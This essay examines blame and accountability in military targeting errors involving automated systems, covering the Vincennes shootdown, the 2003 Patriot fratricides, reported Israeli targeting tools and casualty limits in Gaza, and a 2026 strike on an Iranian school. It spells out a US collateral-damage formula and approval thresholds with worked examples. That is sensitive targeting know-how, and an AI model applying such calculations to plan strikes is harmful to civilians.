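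Rogers had permission to fire at 20 miles but did not, because the ship had not detected a fighter's radar. By the time the aircraft was about ten miles away, he thought he could wait no longer, because his missiles would become less effective at closer range and an F-14 might already be close enough to attack.

Fogarty listed sixteen considerations behind the decision. Several were true, including the aircraft's course towards the ship and its failure to answer, but the reports that it was sending a military code and descending were false. Another consideration was that the airliner was off the centre line of its air corridor. It was off by a little over three miles, in a corridor twenty miles wide.

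Rogers's superiors disagreed about how much the reported descent mattered. General George Crist, who led US Central Command, thought the adviser's last report of a rapid descent may have been "pivotal". Crowe doubted it was decisive. He argued that, even without the F-14 label, the aircraft would still have been an assumed enemy approaching the ship during a battle, and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way.

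Crowe's argument shifts blame from the petty officer and the adviser to whoever wrote the rules. If the captain would have fired even with a correct altitude and no F-14 label, any airliner that took off late from Bandar Abbas and did not answer warnings was in serious danger when it flew towards an American ship in a fight. Crist announced that he would correct the order labelling all tracks from Iran as assumed enemies. But if the captain fired because of the false report that the plane was descending, checking a working display might have saved 290 people.

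### Whom the inquiry faulted

Fogarty found no negligent or culpable conduct by anyone in the Navy. He also wrote that Rogers "might not have engaged" if he had relied only on the computer's information. He thought Iran shared responsibility because it had let an airliner fly over a battle.

Crist also supported Rogers but criticised the adviser. Rogers had trusted the adviser, and the petty officers had made their mistakes under extreme pressure. The adviser had trusted the petty officers and told investigators that he had no reason to doubt his colleagues, but he was an experienced officer whose job was to assess the air threat, and the correct altitude was on the console in front of him.

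Crowe replied that nobody in combat can double-check every report, and that a ship's crew must work as a team. He agreed that the adviser or the officer at the air-warfare station should confirm important reports in future, especially those that change just before a captain fires. But he found no culpable conduct and assigned Iran "the principal responsibility", whereas Fogarty had said only that Iran shared responsibility.

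Crist had also reported an administrative censure of one person, whose name is redacted in the published copy. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci approved the findings but told Crist to withdraw the censure, according to a memorandum in another copy of the US Department of Defense report. The Navy did not discipline anyone. Rogers kept his command until 1989 and later received the Legion of Merit, a military decoration, for his service as captain. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay the Iranian victims' families $61.8 million, without admitting legal liability.

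Crist had the better argument about the adviser. The adviser's ignorance is less of an excuse because it was his job to know the answer and he could have found it by looking down. The strongest point in the adviser's favour is that only 20 to 30 seconds passed between the first report of a descent and Rogers's decision. That may be a reason to keep the censure mild, as Crist's apparently was, but it does not show that the adviser did nothing wrong.

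### The Tornado on the Patriot's screen

Patriot is a ground-based system that uses radar and software to track aircraft and missiles and guide interceptors towards them. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, its task was to stop ballistic missiles. It had no assigned role against aircraft, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defense secretary. But a battery could defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals.

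Shortly before 3 a.m. on 23 March, Tornado ZG710 was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The Patriot software compared each tracked object's flight path and other features with stored criteria for anti-radiation missiles. Its programmers had made these criteria broad enough to cover the many such missiles available around the world, and the descending Tornado met them.

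The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British board of inquiry, reports that a symbol on the Patriot crew's screen indicated an anti-radiation missile coming directly towards them. The battery sent an IFF query and got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and they fired. The interceptor hit the Tornado at just under 18,000 feet, killing Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams.

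A missing IFF reply was already one of the software's criteria, so it was little use to the crew as a separate check. The board concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a loss of power that triggered no warning in the cockpit. Ground staff had checked the encrypted mode before the engines started, but there was no firm evidence that the aircraft had answered any query during the mission. The battery had also never loaded the codes for a simpler, unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used.

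The crew had little other information. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached their headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board thought a fuller picture of the airspace would probably have helped the crew recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF. The planners had not taken the Patriot positions into account when they set the Tornado's return route.

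No rule required the crew to fire, but their training made firing the default. The Army taught Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They had learned to recognise threats in general but had little practice in spotting false alarms or the particular weapons Iraq had. If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado when its path changed.

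The board listed eight contributory factors, including the criteria, the rules of engagement, the training and the faulty IFF. Ivor Caplin, a junior defence minister, said in a written statement to Parliament that no single cause was to blame, and acknowledged that the rules had not been robust enough to protect a friendly aircraft (Caplin, 2004). US Central Command's investigators found no negligence and concluded that the crew had followed the existing procedures and rules of engagement (*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, 2004).

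### The F/A-18 and the automatic setting

On 2 April, in another engagement, a Patriot shot down a Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The Defense Science Board's public summary does not name the two aircraft, but it reports that the system classified one as an anti-radiation missile and the other as a ballistic missile. The Tornado was the one classified as an anti-radiation missile, so the other must have been White's F/A-18.

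Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes about autonomous weapons, describes the engagement of 2 April in *Army of None* (2018). After the Tornado's loss, crews kept their launchers on standby to prevent another mistaken launch. When a ballistic missile seemed to be approaching, an officer ordered the launchers made ready but gave no order to fire. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready. On this account, people supervised both batteries, but only the one that shot down the Tornado had a human in the loop, because its crew had to act to launch a missile. The crew on duty on 2 April had to act to prevent a launch.

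The Defense Science Board called the Patriot operating protocol "largely automatic" and thought it suitable for heavy missile attacks, which leave little time for discussion. In Iraq, however, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles. If the software had recognised every missile but mistaken one friendly sortie in 4,500 for a missile, it would have produced about nine false warnings and nine real ones. A crew trained to trust every warning would have been wrong about half the time, even though the software classified nearly every aircraft correctly.

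The actual record was much better than that, and none of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths. A slower procedure might have saved the three airmen, but it might also have let a missile through. The board still wanted operators to have more control. It also found that the encrypted IFF mode had performed very poorly, a failure the soldiers in the battery could do nothing about. The mode had also performed very poorly in many earlier exercises, and the board was "puzzled" that nobody had found the resolve to fix it.

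### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) applies the term to people who are blamed when an automated system fails, although they had limited control over it. Blaming the nearest operator protects the system's reputation.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level. The operators misread the situation and shut off emergency pumps that had started automatically. Newspapers blamed human error, and a presidential commission concluded that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures". Elish does not deny that the operators made the accident worse, but she objects that blaming them drew attention away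 from the people who designed the control room and from managers who had ignored a recurring fault.

The Patriot crew who shot down the Tornado match her description of limited control. They had not written the criteria or the rules, and they could not repair an aircraft's transponder. A press report republished by the AI Incident Database called the crew inexperienced, while the British board described them as fully trained. Both official inquiries examined causes well beyond the crew's actions, and the American investigators cleared the crew of negligence. The inquiries explained the deaths well but held no particular person to account, so the main difficulty was the problem of many hands.

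Compliance may explain some of the difference. At Three Mile Island the operators overrode an automatic safety system, so critics could say that the system would have worked if left alone. The Patriot crew did what the Army had taught them. Punishing them would have required the Army to explain what they should have done instead, and might have made other crews hesitate when a real missile arrived.

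On the Vincennes, the people closest to the decision had more control than Elish's idea assumes. Rogers could have held his fire longer, and his adviser could have checked the altitude. Blaming the adviser for failing to do so would not have been scapegoating, but blaming him alone would have been unfair, because others had designed a large screen that did not show altitude and ordered crews to assume that Iranian aircraft were enemies.

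Fogarty praised the Aegis system as excellent and attributed the mistaken reports of a descent to human stress, much as the commission on Three Mile Island, one of Elish's cases, contrasted sound equipment with human failures. But he excused the crew, and Crowe placed most of the blame on Iran. Elish's idea therefore fits the investigators' explanation of the error better than the Navy's treatment of the sailors. An armed force depends on people being willing to fire, so it has a reason to protect them when they fire by mistake. A company defending its product may not have that reason.

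### Trusting people and trusting software

The Vincennes and Patriot cases do not support a general rule that crews should trust the computer or that they should distrust it. Rogers's adviser could have corrected his mistake by looking at the computer's reading. The Patriot crew already believed the computer and needed information from another source, such as a flight plan or a call to headquarters.

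Automation bias may have influenced the Patriot crew, but they had also been trained to trust the system. The adviser on the Vincennes made a similar mistake in trusting the petty officers. He had worked with them before and found them reliable, so he passed on what they said.

Crowe recommended showing on the large screen whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so that a captain could see it without asking. That would have addressed the error on the Vincennes, but a better screen in the Patriot battery would still have shown the Tornado as a missile. The commander of the RAF's Strike Command called for a cockpit warning whenever a Tornado's IFF failed, and for a test of every aircraft's IFF after take-off. Either measure might have alerted the Tornado's crew to the fault before they flew back towards a battery that was checking for an IFF reply.

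## Israeli targeting systems and civilian casualty limits in Gaza

In the Gaza war, which began after Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, Israeli officers approved strikes on thousands of targets that software had helped to find. Orders reportedly set how many civilians a strike could endanger before a more senior officer had to approve it. Israel keeps those orders secret, but the United States has released an older version of its own method for estimating civilian harm, which shows how such a limit works.

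### The American method

Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), an analyst first draws a circle around the target. Its radius, taken from tables, is the distance within which the weapon could do unacceptable harm to civilians or their buildings. If nothing civilian lies inside the circle, the estimate is "low" and the analyst stops. Otherwise the analyst goes on to the next of five levels, where restrictions on the weapon usually make the radius smaller.

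| Level | What the analyst examines | Resulting restriction on the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Whether the target is identified and lawful, whether civilians also use it, and what lies within range of almost any conventional weapon | None |
| 2 | The range of guided weapons in general | A guided weapon |
| 3 | The range of a particular weapon and fuze | That weapon and fuze |
| 4 | How well nearby buildings would withstand the blast | Usually a warhead that explodes underground or inside the target |
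| 5 | How many civilians the attack would kill or injure | If necessary, a time of day |

At the fifth level, the analyst makes a calculation for each civilian building within the radius:

casualties = (affected floor area ÷ 1,000) × people per 1,000 square feet × casualty factor

The analyst takes the number of people in each building from a table for that type of building, with separate values for day and night, unless intelligence officers know more about the particular place. For people indoors, the casualty factor is 1 near the explosion and 0.25 farther out. The analyst adds up the estimates for all the buildings, rounds up, and compares the total with a threshold called the noncombatant and civilian casualty cutoff value. The president or the defense secretary sets this threshold for each operation, and if neither has, the regional commander does. A strike with an estimate above the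 threshold needs the approval of the defense secretary or the president, unless they have delegated that power.

### One strike under three limits

Suppose a captain has been delegated the power to approve any strike within the threshold, and a general must approve the rest. The target is a workshop where the enemy stores rockets and no civilians work. A family house stands next door, and the edge of an apartment block lies within the radius. All the figures are invented.

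| Building | Affected floor area (square feet) | People per 1,000 square feet, day / night | Casualty factor | Casualties, day / night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House | 2,400 | 2.5 / 5 | 1 | 6 / 12 |
| Apartment block | 6,000 | 2 / 4 | 0.25 | 3 / 6 |
| Total | | | | 9 / 18 |

For the same rockets, bomb and neighbours, the threshold determines who can approve the strike. At a threshold of 5, the general has to approve it at any hour. If headquarters raises the threshold to 10, the captain can approve the strike by day, and at 20 the captain can also approve it at night.

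The last question in the American method has two parts: whether the harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage, and whether the decision has to go to a higher command. The civilian casualty threshold settles only the second part, so a strike that falls below it is no easier to justify. An attack that would kill one child to destroy a rusty truck falls below most thresholds but could still be unlawful.

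The estimate also excludes people walking or driving past. It assumes that the weapon will work and that the target has been correctly identified, although according to the instruction, most incidents of collateral damage result from mistaken identification. In the hypothetical strike on the baker, the estimate was zero because the software had classed his van as the target and nobody knew that his sons were in it.

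The US method for estimating collateral damage still requires planners to look for a smaller bomb or a better time to strike before they ask how many people they may kill. *Joint Targeting Cycle and Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology (CDM)*, a 2009 Joint Staff briefing for military lawyers, claimed that no nation had ever gone to such lengths to avoid civilian casualties. Defense Daily reports that the Pentagon dropped the numerical cutoff for civilian casualties from its doctrine in 2018, a change the Pentagon has listed among the lessons of its war against Islamic State. It kept the rest of the method, and a Joint Chiefs of Staff course syllabus from August 2026 still includes the casualty worksheet.

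### Gospel and Lavender

Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) proposes buildings and other physical objects as possible targets. In a statement first published in June 2024 and updated in October 2026, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) say that it combines separate datasets and suggests objects that may have a link to an armed group. An analyst must examine the basis for each suggestion before calling the object a target. The IDF first used Gospel in operations in 2021, according to the IDF (2024).

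Abraham (2023), in *‘A Mass Assassination Factory’*, describes a less careful process. His article for +972 Magazine and Local Call, two Israeli publications, relies largely on unnamed current and former intelligence officers. They told him that Gospel could generate targets almost automatically, far faster than people could, and that a person looked at each target before an attack but did not need to spend long on it.

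In *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), six unnamed intelligence officers who had served in the war describe Lavender as software that rated nearly everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. The software was trained on data about known militants and looked for similar traits in other people, such as belonging to a messaging group with a known militant or changing phones often. Human Rights Watch (2024) concluded that the Israeli tools apparently rely on continuous surveillance of all Palestinians in Gaza, but it could not document when or where the military used them.

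In the first weeks of the war, the Lavender program marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants, according to +972 Magazine. Officers told the magazine that the army checked a sample of several hundred names by hand, found about 90 percent of them correct, and then gave sweeping approval to use the lists. After that, an officer typically spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to check that the person was a man. Another program, called Where's Daddy?, reportedly alerted the military when a listed man came home, often to his family.

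### The reported limits

The officers who spoke to Abraham also said that the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a junior militant, and on several occasions more than 100 in a strike on a senior commander. The New York Times investigation *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024) reached similar figures. It reports that an order issued at 1 p.m. on 7 October let mid-ranking officers endanger up to 20 people in each strike. In earlier wars with Hamas, officers had approved many strikes only after concluding that no civilian would be hurt. Dawn, citing Reuters, adds that the high command approved the few strikes expected to endanger far more civilians, and that the military removed a daily limit on the total number of civilians its strikes could endanger.

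Before the order, according to The Jerusalem Post's summary of the findings, the military struck rank-and-file fighters only when they were alone outside. After it, with a civilian casualty limit of 20, a mid-ranking officer could approve a strike on a junior fighter at home.

The two investigations also described a rough method of estimating how many civilians were in a house. Abraham's sources said that if the army believed half the residents of a neighbourhood had left, the software counted a house that normally held ten people as holding five. The Times called the method a "crude statistical model", according to Nukta's *Israeli military loosened rules of engagement at start of Gaza war*. This would be equivalent to halving the number of people per 1,000 square feet in the American formula. The estimate for the invented night strike would drop from 18 casualties to 9, which would be allowed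 even under a limit of 10. But if the family next door had taken in relatives who had fled their homes, the true figure might be higher than 18, while the captain's estimate would still be 9.

The evidence for the civilian casualty limits is stronger than the evidence about Lavender. According to GDN Online, the Times interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, including more than 25 who had helped select targets. Many of these sources were also unnamed, but the Times found them itself. The 20-second figure and the error rate for Lavender come from Abraham's six officers. Fortune (2024) notes that +972 shared their accounts with the Guardian, so the Guardian's report on Lavender does not independently confirm them.

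The deaths in October 2023 are at least consistent with looser limits. *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians* reports that Airwars, a London group that monitors civilian harm, documented 136 strikes that each killed at least 15 people. The count does not show what officers expected before each strike, or which targets came from software.

### The Israeli military's reply

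The IDF say it is completely false that the tools select targets autonomously or that the military uses them to break international law. In their reply to the Guardian, they said they use no artificial intelligence that identifies militants or "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". They describe Lavender as a database that cross-references existing intelligence, and say that being listed in it is not enough to make a person a target.

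The IDF say that their procedures divide targeting decisions among several people. An analyst with the necessary training and authority independently examines the intelligence and decides whether an object or person meets the legal definition of a target. An authorised intelligence officer must approve that finding. An operational commander then decides whether to strike, after hearing legal, humanitarian and military advice. The IDF say that each strike needs its own assessment of the expected advantage and civilian harm, and that their procedures forbid approving strikes by category. They also say that the tools reduce mistakes by helping analysts find all the relevant intelligence.

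The military also argues that commanders have to judge a strike on the information they have at the time, so a high death toll does not prove that they judged badly. It adds that Hamas places fighters and equipment among civilians, which makes targets harder to find and to strike without harming others. In its statement to the Times, the military acknowledged that its rules of engagement had changed after 7 October but maintained that its forces had kept to the law.

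Parts of the two accounts could both be true. The IDF describes what its directives require, while the officers Abraham interviewed describe what they say people did during a few chaotic weeks. Officers could have been required to examine each target independently and still, with hundreds of names to get through, have spent only 20 seconds on each. The IDF does not say in its statements how long analysts took, how often they rejected a name, or how many names were wrong.

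The two sides contradict each other about the rating. Software that scores people on their resemblance to known militants predicts whether someone is a militant, and the IDF deny having any system that does this. No independent test of either tool has become public, so outsiders cannot tell who is right. In a 2021 book published under a pen name, the commander of the signals intelligence unit 8200 proposed a machine to overcome the "human bottleneck" in finding and approving targets. The book is some indirect evidence of what senior officers wanted, but it does not show that the army built the machine Abraham describes.

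A military spokesman's remark that Lavender is not a list of people "eligible for attack" may matter less than it appears. UPI (2024) pointed out that Israel claims the right to attack any member of Hamas, so a database of suspected members is in effect a list of potential targets. The military's best answer is that an analyst has to confirm each name first, but the officers dispute whether that happened. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence institute RUSI, adds that even a tool for sorting intelligence would be a decision-support system, and analysts would need to understand how it works.

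### What a small error rate does

If Abraham's figures are correct and the sample was typical, the army had wrongly marked 3,700 people as militants, 10 percent of the 37,000 on the list. This is not an estimate of deaths, because the army did not strike everyone on the list. At 20 seconds a name, one officer could check the whole list in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour shifts. Checking that each person was a man would have caught the women listed by mistake, but not the men wrongly marked as militants.

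An error rate can also make errors seem much rarer than they are, depending on what it measures. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that software rates a million adults, including 20,000 fighters, and lists everyone at or above a cut-off.

| Cut-off | Fighters listed | Civilians listed | Share of civilians listed | Civilians as a share of the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 12,000 | 980 | 0.1% | 8% |
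| 80 | 18,000 | 4,900 | 0.5% | 21% |

At a cut-off of 80, the software would clear 99.5 percent of civilians, but more than one in five people on the list would still be civilians, because civilians so greatly outnumber fighters. Lowering the cut-off from 90 to 80 adds 6,000 fighters and 3,920 civilians. Whoever lowers it can predict roughly how many civilians will be added, but not who they will be. An officer who later confirms one of their names will know who the man is without knowing that he is a civilian.

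One of Abraham's sources said that the size of the real list depended on where the army set the threshold, and that a lower threshold brought in police officers and civil defence workers. A wrong listing also distorts the casualty estimate. The listed man counts as the target, so his own death is left out of the total, and his family's deaths are weighed against a military advantage that does not exist. If the man is a schoolteacher, a strike on his house that kills him and five relatives kills six civilians for no military advantage, but the form the officer signs would look the same as the form for a proportionate attack with five civilian casualties.

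### Who made the choice

Suppose the captain approves the night strike on the workshop only because the estimate of 18 casualties is below the limit of 20. The general who raised that limit from 5 didn't know about the house next door, but he decided that strikes like this one would not need review by anyone of his rank. He was also better placed than the captain to foresee the total. If captains approve 200 such strikes with an average estimate of 10 casualties, the general has accepted about 2,000 casualties, while each captain has seen only a few of them. He may have had good reasons. After 7 October, Israeli commanders feared another attack, and a headquarters that insists on reviewing every strike may be too slow to prevent one. The general should be the one who has to make that argument for his choice.

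The captain still makes a decision, because the limit allows him to approve the strike without requiring him to. He could conclude that a few rockets do not justify 18 deaths. According to the IDF, the rules require a separate judgment about each strike, so an officer who only compares the expected deaths with the limit has broken them. The official account therefore places more responsibility on individual commanders than the unnamed officers' account does. If superiors told officers to accept the list and left them 20 seconds for each name, the superiors took away most of the judgment that the written rules require.

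The officers who spoke to Abraham have some reason to describe themselves as rubber stamps, since it makes them seem less to blame. But their own account does not excuse them completely. They said they knew that about one name in ten was wrong, so Thompson would not accept ignorance as an excuse. An officer in that position could at least have asked for more time, or objected to striking men in their homes based on a rating, though it is unclear how much difference one objection would have made.

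Whoever set the rating cut-off made a separate choice about who counted as a target. In Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, an openly fictional account of a strike, software scores a man called Christo at seven out of ten, and the army treats everyone at seven or above as an enemy fighter. An analyst has three minutes to review the evidence, skips some of it and confirms the score. With a cut-off of eight, the software would not have classed Christo as a fighter. The analyst is at fault for skipping evidence, but the person who chose seven had more influence over how many people like Christo ended up on the list, and probably had weeks to decide.

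The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller argues that such cases do not create a special problem, because soldiers who make honest mistakes without software usually escape punishment too. He thinks a gap in accountability should worry us only if it is larger than the existing one. Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, replies that this comparison assumes human and machine errors can be separated. She argues that in systems like Gospel and Lavender, people label the data and set the parameters, the software shapes what later users see, and a wrong strike is likely to result from several linked errors. She wants investigators to examine the whole arrangement, including its programmers, and does not accept that a gap is inevitable.

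Bo is right about where to look, but examining everyone can end with nobody in particular to blame, as the Tornado inquiries did. In Gaza, the casualty limit and the rating cut-off should be easier to investigate, because each was a decision that somebody could have made differently. Whether such a decision could amount to a crime depends partly on intent. The Times reported the exact time of the 7 October order and traced it to Israel's military leadership. Nobody has published an equivalent order for Lavender's cut-off, and according to the military, there was no rating.

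## The strike on the Minab school in 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two US Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The missiles hit the site they were aimed at. American planners had listed it as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, Iran's most powerful armed force, and nobody had removed it from the target list after part of the compound became a school.

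The error in Minab was an out-of-date record of a building, as in the invented strike on the baker, whereas the main dispute about software in Gaza is whether it rated people as militants. *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school*, a Bloomberg News investigation published by the Los Angeles Times, gives the fullest account of how the outdated record led to an attack. It relies mostly on unnamed officials, including some who took part in the Pentagon's inquiry and said they could share only part of what it found. The details of the targeting chain below come from those officials unless another source is cited.

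### How the school became a target

American intelligence had identified the site as a military compound years before the war. The school stands on the compound's inner border, according to Human Rights Watch (2026). Commercial satellite images show that, apparently by 2017, the school had its own entrances and walls separating it from the base. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a soccer pitch and play markings. The school operated openly, and anyone could have bought a recent image showing that the site had changed.

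In 2019 an American analyst noticed the changes and logged remarks about them, but in a system with no connection to the main military intelligence database, which supplies information for targeting. The people choosing targets would therefore not see the remarks. In the baker's case, by contrast, the analyst read a report and forgot to act on it. It is unclear whether the 2019 analyst recognised the site as a school or had any way to correct the main database.

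US Central Command (Centcom), which runs American operations in the Middle East, carried out the strike. Its officers created the target coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to a New York Times report summarised by Middle East Eye. The Times's sources, also unnamed, had been briefed on the investigation.

In the last days of February, Pentagon officials were looking for strikes that would paralyse Iran's military before it could respond. The Revolutionary Guard's naval division was high on Centcom's list. Staff entered the Minab site, still classified as a Revolutionary Guard facility, into the Maven Smart System along with other potential targets. It was then among the targets recommended for the first day.

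The site then had to pass through the rest of the targeting chain, which traditionally includes intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, officers who match weapons to targets, lawyers, commanders and launch crews. Little is publicly known about which of them looked at this target, for how long, or with what information. The launch crew probably had the least information, since a Tomahawk flies to coordinates chosen by others and the crew may be hundreds of miles from the target.

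United Nations investigators give a somewhat different reason for the attack. They concluded that the United States had relied on intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, according to the Reuters article in The Straits Times, *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. Both accounts could be true, but they call for different checks, because a report of a commander's location can be wrong within an hour, while a record of a building's use may stay correct for ten years. In either case, a recent photograph would have shown the play markings.

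### What staff expected Maven to catch

Maven, a decision-support system made by the American company Palantir Technologies, merges more than 150 sources of data and lets users plan and coordinate operations, from choosing targets to commanding forces. In earlier conflicts, staff spent hours listing proposed targets and assessing how each served the aims of the operation. Before the attack on Iran, they used Maven to do much of this work in several minutes.

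Old data can look current when it is merged with new data. Suppose a screen shows this morning's drone video of a street, with one building labelled "naval barracks". If the label is from 2012 and the screen does not show its date, an officer could easily assume that it is as recent as the video. The "F-14" label on the Vincennes's large screen had a similar effect, because it was a guess displayed among measurements.

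Some Centcom staff expected Maven to flag stale information or inconsistencies in the intelligence about a target. Officials who described this expectation did not know where it came from. They also said that some staff relied too much on the system's artificial intelligence. Automation bias usually means accepting what a machine reports, but in Minab staff may have taken the lack of a warning as a sign that the intelligence was sound, even though Maven may not have been built to give such warnings.

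The Los Angeles Times reports that a Palantir spokesperson told Bloomberg the company was not responsible for the data in Maven or for spotting faults in the intelligence, and that nothing showed the software had caused the error. Two people familiar with Palantir's Pentagon contracts partly supported this position. They said that the government keeps primary responsibility for the quality of the data, but that people who use tools like Maven often come to understand them differently from what the contract specifies.

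After the strike, Palantir reportedly added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag anything that might disqualify it. A person familiar with the work said that the functions had already caught some anomalies. They suggest that an automatic check was feasible, though not that Palantir had ever promised one. If the contracts are as described, the company has a good answer to the charge that it supplied bad data, but a less complete one to the charge that it let users misunderstand the product. Some former senior officers with security clearances work for Palantir inside Centcom's headquarters, where they keep the software running. They were well placed to learn what its users believed, but nobody has shown that they did. The Pentagon could equally have asked for the check before the war, or told its staff that there wasn't one.

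### The reports about Claude

Some news reports say that Maven also ran Claude, a large language model made by the American company Anthropic. No known published finding links Claude to the choice of the school. The officials who described the Pentagon's inquiry blamed excessive reliance on Maven's artificial intelligence, a broad description because Maven has many parts.

Claude cannot have caused the original error, because the record was out of date by about 2017 and Anthropic was founded in 2021. The model may have had nothing to do with this target. If it did handle the target, it could have repeated the old classification in a summary, helped to rank the site, or failed to flag that the record conflicted with newer images. To find out, investigators would need a log of what staff asked the model and what it returned. The Aegis recordings gave Admiral Fogarty evidence of that kind in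 1988.

### A thousand targets in a day

American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours. The officials said that the Trump administration had demanded an overwhelming assault, and that its order shortened the time for settling the target list. Hitting so many targets at once had a military purpose, since an enemy can fire any missiles that still work. But the United States and Israel chose when to attack in February 2026, unlike the captain of the Vincennes, who had an unidentified aircraft flying towards him. If Centcom needed another week to check its list, its superiors could have weighed the risks of waiting.

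Under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, the Pentagon had also dismantled most of its civilian harm mitigation units, whose staff might have asked for that week. They map the civilians around a target, estimate how many are present and suggest less dangerous ways to strike. The Biden administration had built up this work after a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in 2021. People with direct knowledge of the cuts said that several teams together lost about 90 percent of their staff, leaving fewer than 20 people. Centcom's team went from ten people to one.

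No member of that team reviewed the Minab site. The officials blamed both the cuts and a separate decision to leave the team out of planning. The team's review was not mandatory, although it had become routine in recent years. A review might not have raised doubts about the site, since someone who trusted the classification might have estimated only the danger to people near a naval facility. A collateral damage estimate similarly leaves out the people inside a wrongly identified target.

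Suppose, for illustration, that comparing one target's record with a recent satellite image takes fifteen minutes and that a list has 1,000 targets. The comparisons would take 250 hours. Ten people working eight-hour days could finish in just over three days, while one person would need about six working weeks. Three days may have been too long once the order had arrived, but most of the work could have been done before then, and the painted walls had been visible for eight years.

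### Who could have stopped the strike

The table shows what each contributor knew, what their job required, and whether acting differently would have prevented the attack. The second column relies mostly on unnamed officials. The last two columns are inferences from what those officials said and from how targeting normally works.

| Contributor | What they knew | What their role required | Would acting differently have stopped the strike? |
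|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence staff who kept the target record | That the site had been a military compound. Whether they saw later images is unknown | Keep the record current | Yes, if they had reclassified the school before planning began |
| The analyst of 2019 | That the site had changed, though perhaps not that it was a school | Record the change. Any duty to pursue it further is unknown | Probably, if the note had reached the main database and someone had acted on it |
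| Managers of the two unconnected systems | Unknown, but they could have found out that notes in one did not reach the other | Get corrections to the people who choose targets | Probably, for the same reason |
| Centcom staff who prepared the target | The old classification. Some believed Maven would flag stale data | Verify that the site was military | Yes, if they had looked at a recent image |
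| Lawyers and commanders who reviewed or approved it | Unknown, possibly no more than the classification | Question a target that nobody had properly verified | Yes, if they had asked for a recent image |
| Palantir | That the government supplied the data. Whether it knew what staff expected is unknown | Supply working software and explain its limits | Possibly, if it had added the later check sooner or corrected the expectation |
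| Centcom's remaining civilian-harm specialist | Apparently nothing about the site | Review targets when asked | Unclear, and nobody asked |
| Hegseth | That he was cutting staff who worked to protect civilians, but as far as is known nothing about the school | Make sure that somebody still did the necessary work | Unclear, since a full team might also have missed the error |
| Officials who demanded the first-day assault | Its scale and speed, but as far as is known nothing about the school | Leave enough time to verify targets | Possibly, if Centcom had used the extra time to check old records |
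| The launch crew | Probably the coordinates and the order | Carry out an order unless it was plainly unlawful | Only by refusing for no reason they could have seen |

Many people in the table could have prevented the strike on their own, because one well-founded objection is normally enough to take a building off the target list. A reviewer who had looked at a photograph and reported a playground would probably have saved the children, whatever the others had missed. "Someone else would have done it" is therefore a poor excuse for the Minab strike. In a nuclear launch squadron, by contrast, the missiles still launch if one of the five crews refuses.

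The more tempting excuse is that someone else would have checked. Suppose each of four reviewers overlooks an outdated record one time in ten. All four will miss the same record only once in 10,000 cases if they work independently, but one time in ten if the last three assume that the first has checked. Adding reviewers makes a list safer only if they check it themselves, and a belief that the software had already looked for stale data would have given all of them the same reason not to check.

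The 2019 analyst seems to deserve the least blame of anyone who handled the intelligence, because the analyst did record the change. The Centcom staff who prepared the target, and whoever approved it, are harder to excuse. They did not know that the site was a school, but checking how it was used was part of their work and would not have required secret information. Dennis Thompson's argument about foreseeable mistakes applies directly to them, since buildings often change use.

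How far the time limit excuses the officers depends on what they told their superiors. An officer who reported that there was no time to check old records, and was ordered to go ahead, bears less responsibility than one who said nothing, because much of it passed to the superior who gave the order. No published account establishes whether anyone in the chain reported the problem or even thought to.

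Hegseth and the officials who demanded the assault made decisions that affected every target on the list, though they did not choose the school and the evidence does not show that they knew about it. If one record in a hundred was out of date (another invented figure), a first day of 1,000 targets would have included ten wrong ones. A leader who orders that many strikes in a hurry, after removing most of the specialists in civilian harm, can foresee more deaths without knowing who will die, as can a general who raises a casualty limit. That is a reason to hold such leaders answerable for the rate of error, but the people who failed to check this site are answerable too.

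### The UN mission's finding

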